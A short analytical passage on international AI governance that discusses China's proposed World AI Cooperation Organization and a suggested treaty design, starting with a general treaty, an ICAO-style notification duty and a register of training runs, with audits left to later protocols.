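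China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) calls this the first formal proposal of its kind from a major power and suggests a detailed design, with binding standards and compliance monitoring. China has not committed to that design, so the proposal is weak evidence that China would let outsiders examine its regulators or developers.

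The article also suggests that states begin with a general treaty and add stricter protocols as they reach agreement. It recommends a rule from aviation, under which a state that departs from an ICAO standard must notify the organization. A first AI treaty could combine that duty with a register of training runs and leave audits and inspections to later protocols. Both superpowers might find this easier to sign, but until those protocols took effect, other countries would have to rely on each state's own account of how well it supervised its developers.
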